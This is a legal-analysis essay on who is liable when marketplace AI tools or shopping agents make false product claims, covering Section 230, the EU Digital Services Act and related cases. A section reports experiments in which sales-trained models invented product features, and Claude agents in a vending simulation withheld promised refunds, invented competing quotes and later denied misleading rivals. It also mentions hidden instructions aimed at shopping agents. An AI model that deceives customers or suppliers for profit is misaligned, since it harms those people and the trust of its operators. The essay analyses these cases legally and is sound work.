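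A shop that sues for false association over the use of its own trademark should not have to argue about who wrote the listing, because Section 230 does not limit intellectual property law. The Ninth Circuit decided in 2019 that this exception can cover a Lanham Act claim only if the claim itself involves intellectual property, as a trademark claim does.

### The sunscreen lawsuit and Amazon's shopping assistant

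Amazon's AI also answers questions about products, and a lawsuit filed on 30 April 2026 raises the question of who is responsible for what it leaves out. Consumers allege that children's sunscreens sold by Amazon contain lead and other heavy metals, and that its shopping assistant Rufus did not disclose details about the ingredients (Field, 2026, *Amazon Accused Of Selling Kids Sunscreen With Lead*). In June they added an allegation that some sunscreens protect less than advertised.

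The *Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) gives a confusing example of Rufus's omission. A suggested question about whether a sunscreen is water resistant leads to an answer about additives and preservatives. Either Rufus answered the wrong question or the lawyers paired the wrong screenshots. The answer was that the product information gave no explicit details, which may well have been true. An assistant with access only to the listing cannot disclose lead that nobody has tested for. The more important issue, which would arise without any AI, is whether Amazon should have found out about the lead or warned buyers.

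The new allegation concerns an actual claim by the Alexa shopping agent that replaced Amazon's Rufus in May 2026. In answer to a question, Alexa said that a Sun Bum face stick for children offered "SPF 50 broad spectrum protection". Consumer Reports had measured an average SPF of 17. In theory, an SPF 17 sunscreen lets through about 6 per cent of the rays that cause sunburn, nearly three times as much as an SPF 50 sunscreen. But Alexa repeated the number in the product's name, so it did not invent the figure. The two plaintiffs who bought the stick did so in March and May 2024, two years before Alexa replaced Rufus, so they cannot have relied on Alexa's answer and will need to rely on the product page.

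Amazon itself sold most of the sunscreens the plaintiffs describe buying, which makes the case different from one about another seller's listing. In the closest ruling, a federal judge in Washington State refused on 29 December 2025 to dismiss a case about heavy metals in rice. Amazon had argued that the presence of heavy metals in rice was well known, and that Section 230 protected it from liability for content supplied by others (BNN Bloomberg (2025)). Alston & Bird's *For Your Consumption* (2026) explains that the customers had plausibly alleged a duty to disclose the metals under the state's consumer protection law. Amazon still denied that duty in August 2026 (Mealey's *Amazon Responds To Plaintiffs' New Heavy Metals In Rice Complaint* (2026)), and no court has decided in either case whether Amazon is liable.

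Future customers may not get this far, because in August Amazon introduced terms that send most customer claims to arbitration and prohibit class actions, according to Law360's *Amazon Revives Arbitration Clause, Bars Class Actions*. This makes regulators and competing businesses more important, since they have not agreed to those terms by shopping on Amazon.

### The European hosting exemption

Amazon offers Shop Direct only to customers in the United States, so European law would apply only if Amazon brought something similar to Europe. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, gives marketplaces narrower protection than Section 230. Under Article 6, a service that stores information provided by a user is not liable for it as long as the service does not know it is illegal. Once the service knows, it must act quickly to remove the information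 or block access. A claimant seeking damages can also defeat the exemption by showing that the service was aware of facts that made the illegality apparent.

The main difference between European and American law is the effect of a marketplace's knowledge. Planet Green's year of complaints did not weaken Amazon's immunity in the United States, but in Europe, specific and well-supported complaints about false listings could end the exemption for those listings. Article 8 rules out any general duty to monitor, so a marketplace does not have to search all its listings for false claims. Courts and authorities can still order it to stop or prevent an infringement, even while it is exempt from damages.

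Under Article 6(3), marketplaces cannot use the exemption against claims under consumer protection law if they present information, or enable a sale, in a way that would lead an average consumer to believe that the information or product comes from the marketplace itself or from a trader acting under its authority or control. The Act's recitals give the examples of a marketplace that hides the seller's identity until after the sale and one that markets a product in its own name. The exception applies even if the consumer's belief is wrong. For example, a marketplace that prints "our experts confirm: BPA-free" above a seller's claim could not rely on the exemption by proving that no expert had looked at the claim.

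As under Section 230, a claimant who defeats the exemption still has to show that the marketplace broke another rule, such as the EU's ban on misleading commercial practices.

Marketplaces also have duties, though most small ones are exempt. Article 30 requires a marketplace to obtain a trader's name, contact details, proof of identity, payment account and any trade register number before the trader can offer goods to consumers in the Union. The trader must also promise to offer only lawful products. The marketplace must make its best efforts to check that this information is reliable and complete, and must suspend a trader who does not correct it. A buyer misled by a listing can then at least find out whom to sue.

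Article 31 requires marketplaces to design their listing pages so that traders can clearly identify themselves and their products and provide the safety information and labels that the law requires. The marketplace must try to check that traders have supplied this information before it lets them sell, and must later make random checks against official databases of illegal products. These checks can catch a kettle that an authority has recalled, but would rarely catch a false claim about a kettle that is legal to sell. If a marketplace learns that it has carried an illegal product, Article 32 requires it to tell people who bought the product in the previous six months, as long as it has their contact details. Fines for breaking the Act can reach 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

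These duties are an awkward fit for listings like Shop Direct's. A shop whose website a marketplace has copied is not really using the marketplace and has given it no documents or promises, so the marketplace could argue that Article 30 does not apply. But it would be strange if a marketplace could avoid the duty to identify its traders by listing their goods without asking them.

### Three rulings of the EU's Court of Justice

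The Court of Justice developed the idea of an active role in *L'Oréal v. eBay*, which it decided in 2011 under the earlier hosting rules. L'Oréal complained that eBay users were selling counterfeit cosmetics, free samples and goods not intended for Europe. The court held that eBay did not lose the exemption merely because it stored offers, set its terms of service, earned fees and gave customers general information. It would lose the exemption if it had helped sellers in ways that gave it knowledge of or control over their offers, in particular by "optimising the presentation" of the offers or promoting them. Even a passive marketplace would be liable for damages if it had failed to act on facts from which a diligent business should have recognised that an offer was unlawful.

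An AI tool that rewrites a seller's description optimises its presentation almost by definition. That does not quite decide the question, because the judges were concerned with knowledge and control, which the court has treated as alternatives. In a 2021 case about YouTube, the same court held that automatically indexing and recommending videos does not by itself give a platform knowledge of illegal content. A marketplace could argue that an automatic writing tool gives it no knowledge either. The claimant has a stronger argument on control, because the marketplace designed the tool, wrote its instructions and decides which claims it may add.

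The designer Christian Louboutin, who has a trademark in red soles for shoes, sued Amazon over red-soled shoes that other sellers had offered on its site. In *Louboutin v. Amazon*, from December 2022, the judges held that Amazon might itself have used the trademark in its own advertising, if a reasonably observant shopper would have the impression that Amazon was selling the shoes in its own name and on its own account. Relevant facts included that Amazon presented its own and other sellers' offers uniformly, showed its logo on all of them, and stored and shipped goods for other sellers. The judges left it to the national courts to apply this test.

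The ruling was about trademark law and did not decide whether the hosting exemption applied, but it is a useful guide to Article 6(3), which similarly depends on the average consumer's impression. A Buy for Me listing appears among Amazon's own search results, and the buyer confirms the order on an Amazon page. But Amazon displays the shop's name and labels such products separately, and the shop sends the goods. Shoppers who notice the label would probably realise that Amazon is not the seller, though they would have more reason to think that Amazon had checked the listing.

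*Russmedia*, decided on 2 December 2025, imposes the most extensive duties on marketplaces but has the least to do with misleading trade. A user's advert on a Romanian classified-ads site falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The operator removed it less than an hour after she complained, but other websites had already copied it. The court held that the operator was jointly responsible for her personal data. It should have identified adverts containing sensitive data before publication, and checked whether the advertiser was the person shown or had her explicit consent. The hosting exemption did not release it from these duties.

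The judges noted that the operator's terms allowed it to copy, change and pass on adverts for its own purposes, and Amazon's right to modify descriptions seems similar. But the decision rests on the EU's data protection law, which imposes its own duties on anyone who helps decide how and why to use personal data. That law does not require a marketplace to check whether a kettle contains BPA, because what a kettle is made of is not personal data. The decision could matter if an AI tool wrote a testimonial in which a real, named customer described how a massage cushion had relieved her arthritis, because that is sensitive information about her health.

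### The rules applied to marketplace listings

The table shows how the American and European protections would probably apply to a false claim in each kind of listing. It assumes that the listing does not give shoppers the impression that the marketplace is making the claim. If the listing did, Article 6(3) would remove the European exemption in consumer cases.

| Who produced the false claim | Section 230 | Article 6 of the Digital Services Act |
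|---|---|---|
| The seller wrote it | Immune, even after complaints | Exempt until the marketplace knows |
| The seller wrote it and the marketplace's tool rephrased it | Probably immune | Uncertain, because the tool may amount to an active role |
| The marketplace's tool added it to a seller's listing | Probably not immune | Probably not exempt |
| The marketplace copied it from a shop's website without asking | Probably immune | Probably not exempt |
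| The marketplace added it to a listing it produced alone | Probably not immune | Not exempt |

US and European law differ most clearly when a marketplace accurately copies a shop's error. Section 230 covers information from another provider, which probably includes the shop's page. The European exemption covers information that a user has provided for storage, and a shop that never joined the marketplace has provided none. A marketplace might compare itself to a search engine and cite the Berlin ruling that users see AI search results as summaries of other people's websites. That comparison works reasonably well for a link that sends shoppers to the shop's own site, but poorly when the marketplace gives the listing a new title and its agent completes the purchase.

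The row about an added claim matters most for regular sellers. The recitals of the Digital Services Act exclude from liability protection any information that comes from the service itself, including information developed under its editorial responsibility. A seller who presses "generate" has asked the marketplace to store the finished listing, so the marketplace could argue that the seller adopted the text. That argument is more convincing if the seller read and approved the text, but unconvincing if the marketplace published its AI's change because the seller had not replied in time. Either way, the seller will usually be liable too, since a marketplace's loss of protection does not excuse the business selling the goods.

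The hypothetical kettle seller would benefit from keeping a copy of the product data and of every draft. If "BPA-free" appears in the marketplace's draft but not in the seller's data, the copies show that the marketplace added it. Under European law, a dated complaint to the marketplace would also establish when it knew about the problem.

### Would liability end useful tools?

Marketplaces can argue that liability for AI-written text would make such tools too risky to offer. Shop Direct covers 100 million products. If only one listing in a thousand contained a false claim, 100,000 listings would be affected, and nobody could check every listing by hand to find them. Amazon earns no commission on Buy for Me, so even a small expected cost per product might persuade it to close the program. Small shops would lose free exposure, and sellers who write poor English or can't afford a copywriter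 would lose help with their listings. A marketplace that feared the active-role rule might also stop correcting bad descriptions, leaving shoppers worse informed.

This argument has some merit. Amazon says it has sent customers to other shops millions of times, and Burzio was pleased with the extra orders until the complaints began. Amazon also says that shoppers who use its assistant are 60 per cent more likely to complete a purchase. This is weaker evidence of a benefit than it seems, because people who ask detailed questions about a product may already intend to buy it, and a misleading answer can also lead someone to buy.

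The argument does not show that immunity for marketplaces would prevent the errors. Chua would still cancel orders and refund buyers for goods she does not sell. Immunity leaves those costs with shops that did not choose the tool and cannot fix it, and with buyers who cannot see how it works. Amazon can compare its listing with the shop's page before publication, block safety claims that do not appear there, and keep the original title when the software's output is uncertain. It is more likely to do so if it bears some of the cost of errors. The Ninth Circuit's comparison with a physical shop is helpful because a department store that misdescribed another firm's goods in its printed catalogue could not claim immunity on the basis of the catalogue's length.

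The burden on marketplaces also depends on the form of liability. An order to remove a false claim, like the one against Aesthetify, costs a marketplace little and needs no proof of fault. Automatic damages for every error would be a much greater threat, particularly if class actions multiplied them. A reasonable compromise would require a marketplace to correct any false claim its software adds, but to pay damages only if it had been careless or had ignored a complaint. It would keep its protection for claims that sellers supplied and its tool only rephrased. This rule would encourage marketplaces to build tools that stay close to the seller's data, which honest sellers also need.

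Asking shops for consent would solve part of the problem at less cost than litigation. Moon wanted Amazon to ask shops before listing them, and the product feeds Amazon introduced in March show that willing merchants can supply accurate data. An opt-in program would be smaller, and shoppers would find fewer unfamiliar brands. But participating shops would know where their orders came from, could check their listings, and would have agreed to handle customer complaints.

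## Experiments in which selling agents misled without being told to

Several experiments since 2025 suggest that a listing tool with accurate product data and an instruction to be truthful is less likely to write accurate listings if it has also been trained, or told, to make money.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, Stanford researchers El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write more successful sales pitches. They gave the models 1,024 descriptions of electronic goods from Amazon and asked for a paragraph that would encourage customers to buy each product "while staying true to the provided description". Twenty simulated customers, each played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and given a short biography, then chose between two pitches for the same product.

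One method, rejection fine-tuning, trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. The other, text feedback, also trained it to predict the customers' comments. El and Zou then compared the trained models with the untrained ones on 1,024 other products and used GPT-4o to check each pitch against the product description for misrepresentation.

One trained model praised the "soft and flexible silicone material" of a case for a Garmin watch. The product description did not mention silicone, and the untrained model made no claim about the material. This is the same kind of error as the invented kettle's "BPA-free" label.

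### Checking the headline figures

El and Zou's summary reports a 6.3 per cent increase in sales alongside a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for the Llama model, but they come from different training methods and are different kinds of percentage. The table gives the results for both methods, including those from a second experiment in which the customers had demographic profiles instead of biographies.

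| Customers | Model and training | Contests won against the untrained model | Pitches flagged before training | Pitches flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Biographies | Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Biographies | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Biographies | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
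| Demographic profiles | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 54.0% | 1.17% | 1.27% |
| Demographic profiles | Qwen, text feedback | 57.8% | 1.17% | 1.23% |
| Demographic profiles | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 58.8% | 2.44% | 2.70% |
| Demographic profiles | Llama, text feedback | 57.1% | 2.44% | 3.58% |

The 6.3 per cent is the gap, in percentage points, between 56.3 per cent and an even split. The 14 per cent is the relative rise in the share of pitches flagged, from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent, which is only about three more pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, flagging 18, 26 and 26 of the untrained model's and 28, 26 and 26 of the trained model's. The counts were the same in two of the three checks, so the rise could easily be due to GPT-4o's inconsistency.

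The last row is better evidence, because the number of flagged pitches rose from about 25 to about 37, and even the lowest count after training was higher than the highest count before it. The rate also rose in every other row, though often by very little. But Qwen's largest increase in misrepresentation came with almost no extra sales, so the idea that models trade honesty for success fits only some of the results.

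GPT-4o's instructions were also odd. It had to judge whether a pitch would "recommend, instruct, justify, or minimize" unfair or deceptive conduct, but a pitch with a false claim is itself deceptive rather than a recommendation to deceive. A hand check of 20 pitches found that GPT-4o had missed two of the ten misleading ones and wrongly flagged none. The true rates may therefore be somewhat higher, but 20 pitches are too few to estimate by how much.

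El and Zou also asked people to choose between pitches from the trained and untrained Llama models. The 38 participants who passed the attention checks preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2 per cent), close to the simulated result. This shows that the simulated customers' preferences were realistic, but not that anybody would be misled in a shop, because the participants bought nothing and could not find out that a case was not made of silicone.

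El and Zou accept that feedback from real customers, who return goods and write bad reviews, might reduce the problem. That depends on which feedback the developer uses. Clicks arrive at once, weeks before returns do, but a tool that learns from clicks gets much the same signal as the simulated customers gave.

For a seller, the errors models make before sales training may matter more than the effect of that training. At the Llama model's rates, a shop with 10,000 listings would have about 228 misleading ones before sales training and 260 after.

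### Agents that ran a business

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, tests how AI models behave when they run a simulated vending machine business. According to TechFeed, an agent in the company's Vending-Bench 2 test starts with $500 and has a simulated year to negotiate with suppliers, set prices and answer customers. The test scores the agent only on its final bank balance.

Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, made several false statements to improve that balance. It promised a customer a refund and never paid it. Its summary of the year listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successes, according to Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models. It also told a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you", although it had also bought from the supplier's competitors, and got a 40 per cent discount. It told another supplier that rivals had quoted 50 to 80 cents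 for crisps, but no such quotes appeared in the simulation. Futurism reports that in the version where several agents compete, it steered rivals towards expensive suppliers and later denied doing so.

Later models have not steadily improved. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview also lied about refunds or used similar tactics, but that Opus 4.8, in May 2026, dropped these tactics except for occasional price-fixing. A month later, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 told a supplier about "a competing distributor quoting lower" that did not exist. In July, Claude Opus 5 made up supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

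A deployer therefore cannot assume that a tool is still honest after its developer switches to a newer model. It also cannot choose by profit alone, since Opus 4.8 earned less than its predecessor. Honesty may not explain the lower earnings, because Andon Labs found that at its highest setting the model had to compress its memory more than twice as often.

Press reports have overstated the link between deception and profit. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* attributes Opus 5's record of $11,182 to lies and 11 broken agreements with rivals, but TechFeed explains that the record came from the test in which each agent works alone, without rivals. In the competitive round, Opus 5 finished second with about $7,000, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400.

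These agents were also under more pressure than an ordinary instruction to sell would create. For Mythos Preview's competitive test, the instructions threatened underperforming agents with shutdown, according to *Andon Labs*, a profile of the company. The models in the July round knew they were in a simulation, where a false quote may be more like a bluff in a card game. The simulated suppliers and customers could not sue, complain to a regulator or warn others. The agents also made most of their false statements to suppliers, not consumers. The tests show that these models can use deception to make money without being instructed to deceive, but a shop can't infer from the tests how often its own agent would do so.

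Anthropic has also tested agents with real goods. In Project Vend, its 2025 office shop, an earlier Claude model for a time told customers to pay into an account it had hallucinated. The shop gained nothing from this, so it looks like a plain error. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents for 69 employees advertised and haggled over the employees' own belongings. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each on average. The sellers had to hand the goods over to colleagues, who would have noticed a false description. Neither experiment provides much evidence about sellers who will never meet their buyers.

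### Intent, knowledge and foreseeability

The basic rules on misleading trade do not require intent, so these findings do not change them. But claims of fraud, secondary liability or negligence may be decided by whether the agent misled by accident or had a known tendency to mislead.

In English law, a statement is fraudulent if its maker knows it is false, does not believe it, or does not care whether it is true. Suppose a shop's purchasing agent emails a supplier the story about 500 units a month and gets the 40 per cent discount. If nobody at the shop saw the email, it is hard to say who committed fraud. Singapore's test of what the programmer knew would not help, because nobody wrote the sentence in advance.

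The supplier could claim more easily under the Misrepresentation Act 1967. Under that Act, a business whose false statement persuaded another to make a contract must generally pay damages unless it proves that it believed the statement on reasonable grounds. A shop that never saw the agent's email can hardly prove that it believed what the email said. This assumes that a court would treat the email as the shop's own statement, as the judges in Hamm did with a chatbot's answers.

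Recklessness lies between an accident and deliberate fraud. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) describes it as consciously taking a risk that is unreasonable by an outside standard. A shop owner who reads "Refund Avoidance" in an agent's yearly summary and leaves the agent running is plainly aware of the risk. An owner who has only read about the experiments knows that agents sometimes do such things, but not that their own agent has.

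The same distinction limits the use of this research against developers and marketplaces. A marketplace cannot learn from an experiment with watch cases that a particular kettle listing is false, so the experiment would hardly help to prove aiding and abetting. But negligence requires only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and since October 2025 a developer that trains a listing tool on sales data has had a published warning that the tool may mislead without being told to. This could matter in California, where a defendant can still dispute foreseeability under AB 316.

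The precaution also takes little computing time. Each of El and Zou's training runs took one or two hours on a single processor, and all their reported experiments took about 75 hours. A developer that has the resources to train a tool for sales can also count its false claims before and after training. Model providers could screen for risky training too. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini on election material, OpenAI's system rejected the job, but it accepted the sales task. A ban on training for sales would go too far, since most of it is honest, but a provider could ask developers for their counts of false claims.

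### Judging software without reading its mind

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that if liability depends on intention, businesses could escape it by replacing people with software that has none. They propose judging AI by objective standards instead. The law could presume that an AI system intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions, or test whether its conduct was reasonable whatever it intended. The people and companies that design and use the system would be liable, and using software instead of an employee should not reduce the care they owe.

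Under this approach, a court would ask what it would conclude if a human salesperson had made the claim about those 500 units to the supplier. A salesperson who could see the order records would have known the claim was false, so the court could treat the shop as if it had known too. The proposal is attractive because the supplier loses the same amount whether a person or an agent made the claim. But fraud carries a stigma and sometimes heavier damages, and it seems harsh to impose them on a shop owner who told the agent to be honest and checked its emails every week. Ayres and Balkin's second option, a standard of reasonable conduct, suits that owner better.

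*Acting with AI* (2026) objects to such standards, arguing that most judges and juries lack the machine learning expertise to judge whether an AI system's output is reasonable. It proposes judging the developer's design instead. A careful developer would build in checks that stop the agent before important steps, and keep records that show when it departed from the user's instructions.

The objection is weaker for commercial content than for most uses of AI. A jury needs no technical knowledge to compare the claim "silicone" with a data sheet. It would need help to decide whether a different training method would have prevented the error, but courts routinely hear experts on the design of cars and medicines. The proposed checks are useful but limited, because a seller who has to approve 10,000 listings will soon approve them without reading them. The records may be more valuable, since they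 could show what information the agent had when it made the claim.

Other scholars would keep intention and redefine it for software. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) treats this as one way of adapting existing law, alongside a "reasonable robot" standard. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (2026) discusses how to measure a "functional" form of intention. Such a measurement could help show that an agent's false quotes were a strategy, but it would not explain why the agent's owner should be liable for that strategy as fraud.

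There is also disagreement about how strict an objective standard should be. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests, by analogy with human agents, that software built for a specific field should meet a higher standard than a general model doing the same work, but warns that this could discourage large AI companies from building specialised tools. For listings, the higher standard seems worth that risk. A specialised tool can check a claim against the seller's data, and a company would have little excuse for avoiding the standard by selling a general model for the same purpose.

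### When the buyer is also software

Increasingly, no human will read a listing before the sale. In November 2026, Slobodan Manic tested nine models as shopping agents in 6,156 runs. The agents bought an obviously fake deal 37 per cent of the time, but Claude Opus never bought it, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (2026). If each model had the same number of runs, the other eight bought the fake in about 42 per cent of theirs. These rates apply only to agents that encounter this particular fake, and the gap between the models is more informative than the average.

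AI agents can fail without deceiving anyone. In a Visa test reported in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026), they failed nearly half the time at tasks such as buying a television. But other research found agents and chatbots passing on bad offers. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a study in which the company Podqi asked three chatbots about shopping for some 151 brands. Perplexity showed risky sites in 15 per cent of its answers, ChatGPT in 8 and Gemini in 4. Of the answers that included such a site, 57 per cent recommended it and only 9 per cent warned against it.

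Agents also respond to different tricks than people do. Sabbah and Acar (2026), in *Research: Traditional Marketing Doesn't Work on AI Shopping Agents*, tested eight sales tactics on four models. Only product ratings consistently influenced the models as they influence people. Claims of scarcity and struck-through former prices had inconsistent or negative effects. A false "was £60" label might therefore have little effect on an AI agent, but sellers would still have good reason to buy false five-star ratings.

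A chatbot can still pass a false price on to a shopper. In *Cozy Sweater, Cold Scam*, a writer for the security company F-Secure told ChatGPT about a jumper from a suspicious advert, and it repeated that the price was down from $199 to $59.99 and that only six were left. It mentioned some bad reviews, but it had also backed the fake discount while appearing to be an independent adviser.

Sellers can also tune their listings to AI shopping agents. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) presents a mock shop for testing these agents and predicts that sellers will use such simulations to improve their strategies. The main limitation of El and Zou's study would then largely disappear, because the simulated customers used to train a seller's agent would be close to the seller's actual buyers.

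### Is the reasonable consumer still the right measure?

The American, British and EU tests for misleading claims all depend on a reasonable or average consumer. Ceren Canal Aruoba, a consultant, asks in Bloomberg Law's *AI, E-Commerce Test Limits of the Reasonable Consumer Standard* (2026) whether that consumer is "still the decision maker". The law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher argue in The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers* that false advertising law and compulsory disclosures are based on the assumption that a person is thinking about the purchase, which may no longer hold when an agent shops. The law firm CMS calls the application of consumer law to shopping agents in Britain "uncertain and untested" (*AI shopping agents*).

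For an ordinary false claim, the existing test may work better than this suggests. Suppose a shopper tells her agent to buy a BPA-free kettle for under £40, and it buys one falsely labelled BPA-free. She never saw the listing, but the claim had more influence on the purchase than it would have had if she had also been comparing colours. English law already treats a false statement to a human agent as a statement to the person the agent acts for. A court could reach the same result for software by asking whether the claim was likely to leave an ordinary consumer with something other than what she had asked for.

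The reasonable-person test works less well for text that only software will read, such as a hidden instruction to rank one kettle above all others, because no person was meant to see it. A court could ask how a reasonable shopping agent would understand the text, but it would have to choose which agent sets the standard. If it chose Claude Opus, which never bought Manic's fake deal, the seller could argue that no reasonable agent would have been fooled, and people with cheaper agents would lose their protection. The FTC's rule on targeted groups offers a better approach. Under a similar rule, a seller that aims a trick at agents known to fall for it should be liable for its effect on those agents.

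Lauren Willis, a law professor at Loyola, told Bloomberg Law that sellers can now divide consumers up and deceive "all these little groups in slightly different ways", and Canal Aruoba expects courts to need more survey evidence as a result. Proving that a false claim mattered may become easier when the buyer is a software agent. An expert could run the same agent several hundred times with the claim in the listing and several hundred times without it, then compare its purchases. This would only work if the version of the model that made the original purchase was still available.

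Scholars disagree about whether shopping agents will leave consumers better protected. Bartholomew thinks they could help people resist tricks such as prices ending in 99 cents, and Sabbah and Acar's results give him some support. Willis replies that consumers should not have to acquire technology to defend themselves, because "if it's a tech war, the businesses are going to win". Manic's test suggests that a shopper's protection depends heavily on which agent they have. This supports Willis's view if the safest agents cost more.

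In *Consumer Agents* (2026), Rory Van Loo of Boston University argues that American reformers in the 1930s strengthened the unions that helped workers and the stockbrokers who helped investors, but left consumer law as a matter between buyer and seller. He wants to change the law to ensure that consumers' helpers can do their work and are really helping. The second condition matters because agents can also serve someone else. When researchers at Princeton and the University of Washington tested 23 models, 15 favoured a more expensive sponsored flight in more than half of cases (Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026)).

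Bartholomew and Becher propose audited labels that disclose an agent's sources and any sellers it favours, a right for owners to move their shopping history to another agent, and an off switch. These measures would mainly address agents that are disloyal to their owners. A loyal agent that relies on a false listing would pass the audit, and its owner would still need a remedy against the seller.

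That remedy could also be harder to obtain if the buyer's agent logs that a discount looks fake but buys anyway. The law sometimes attributes a human agent's knowledge to the person who employs them, so the seller could argue that the buyer knew the truth. Courts should be slow to accept this argument from a seller who wrote the false claim. Otherwise, a buyer would have a weaker case because their software detected the problem.
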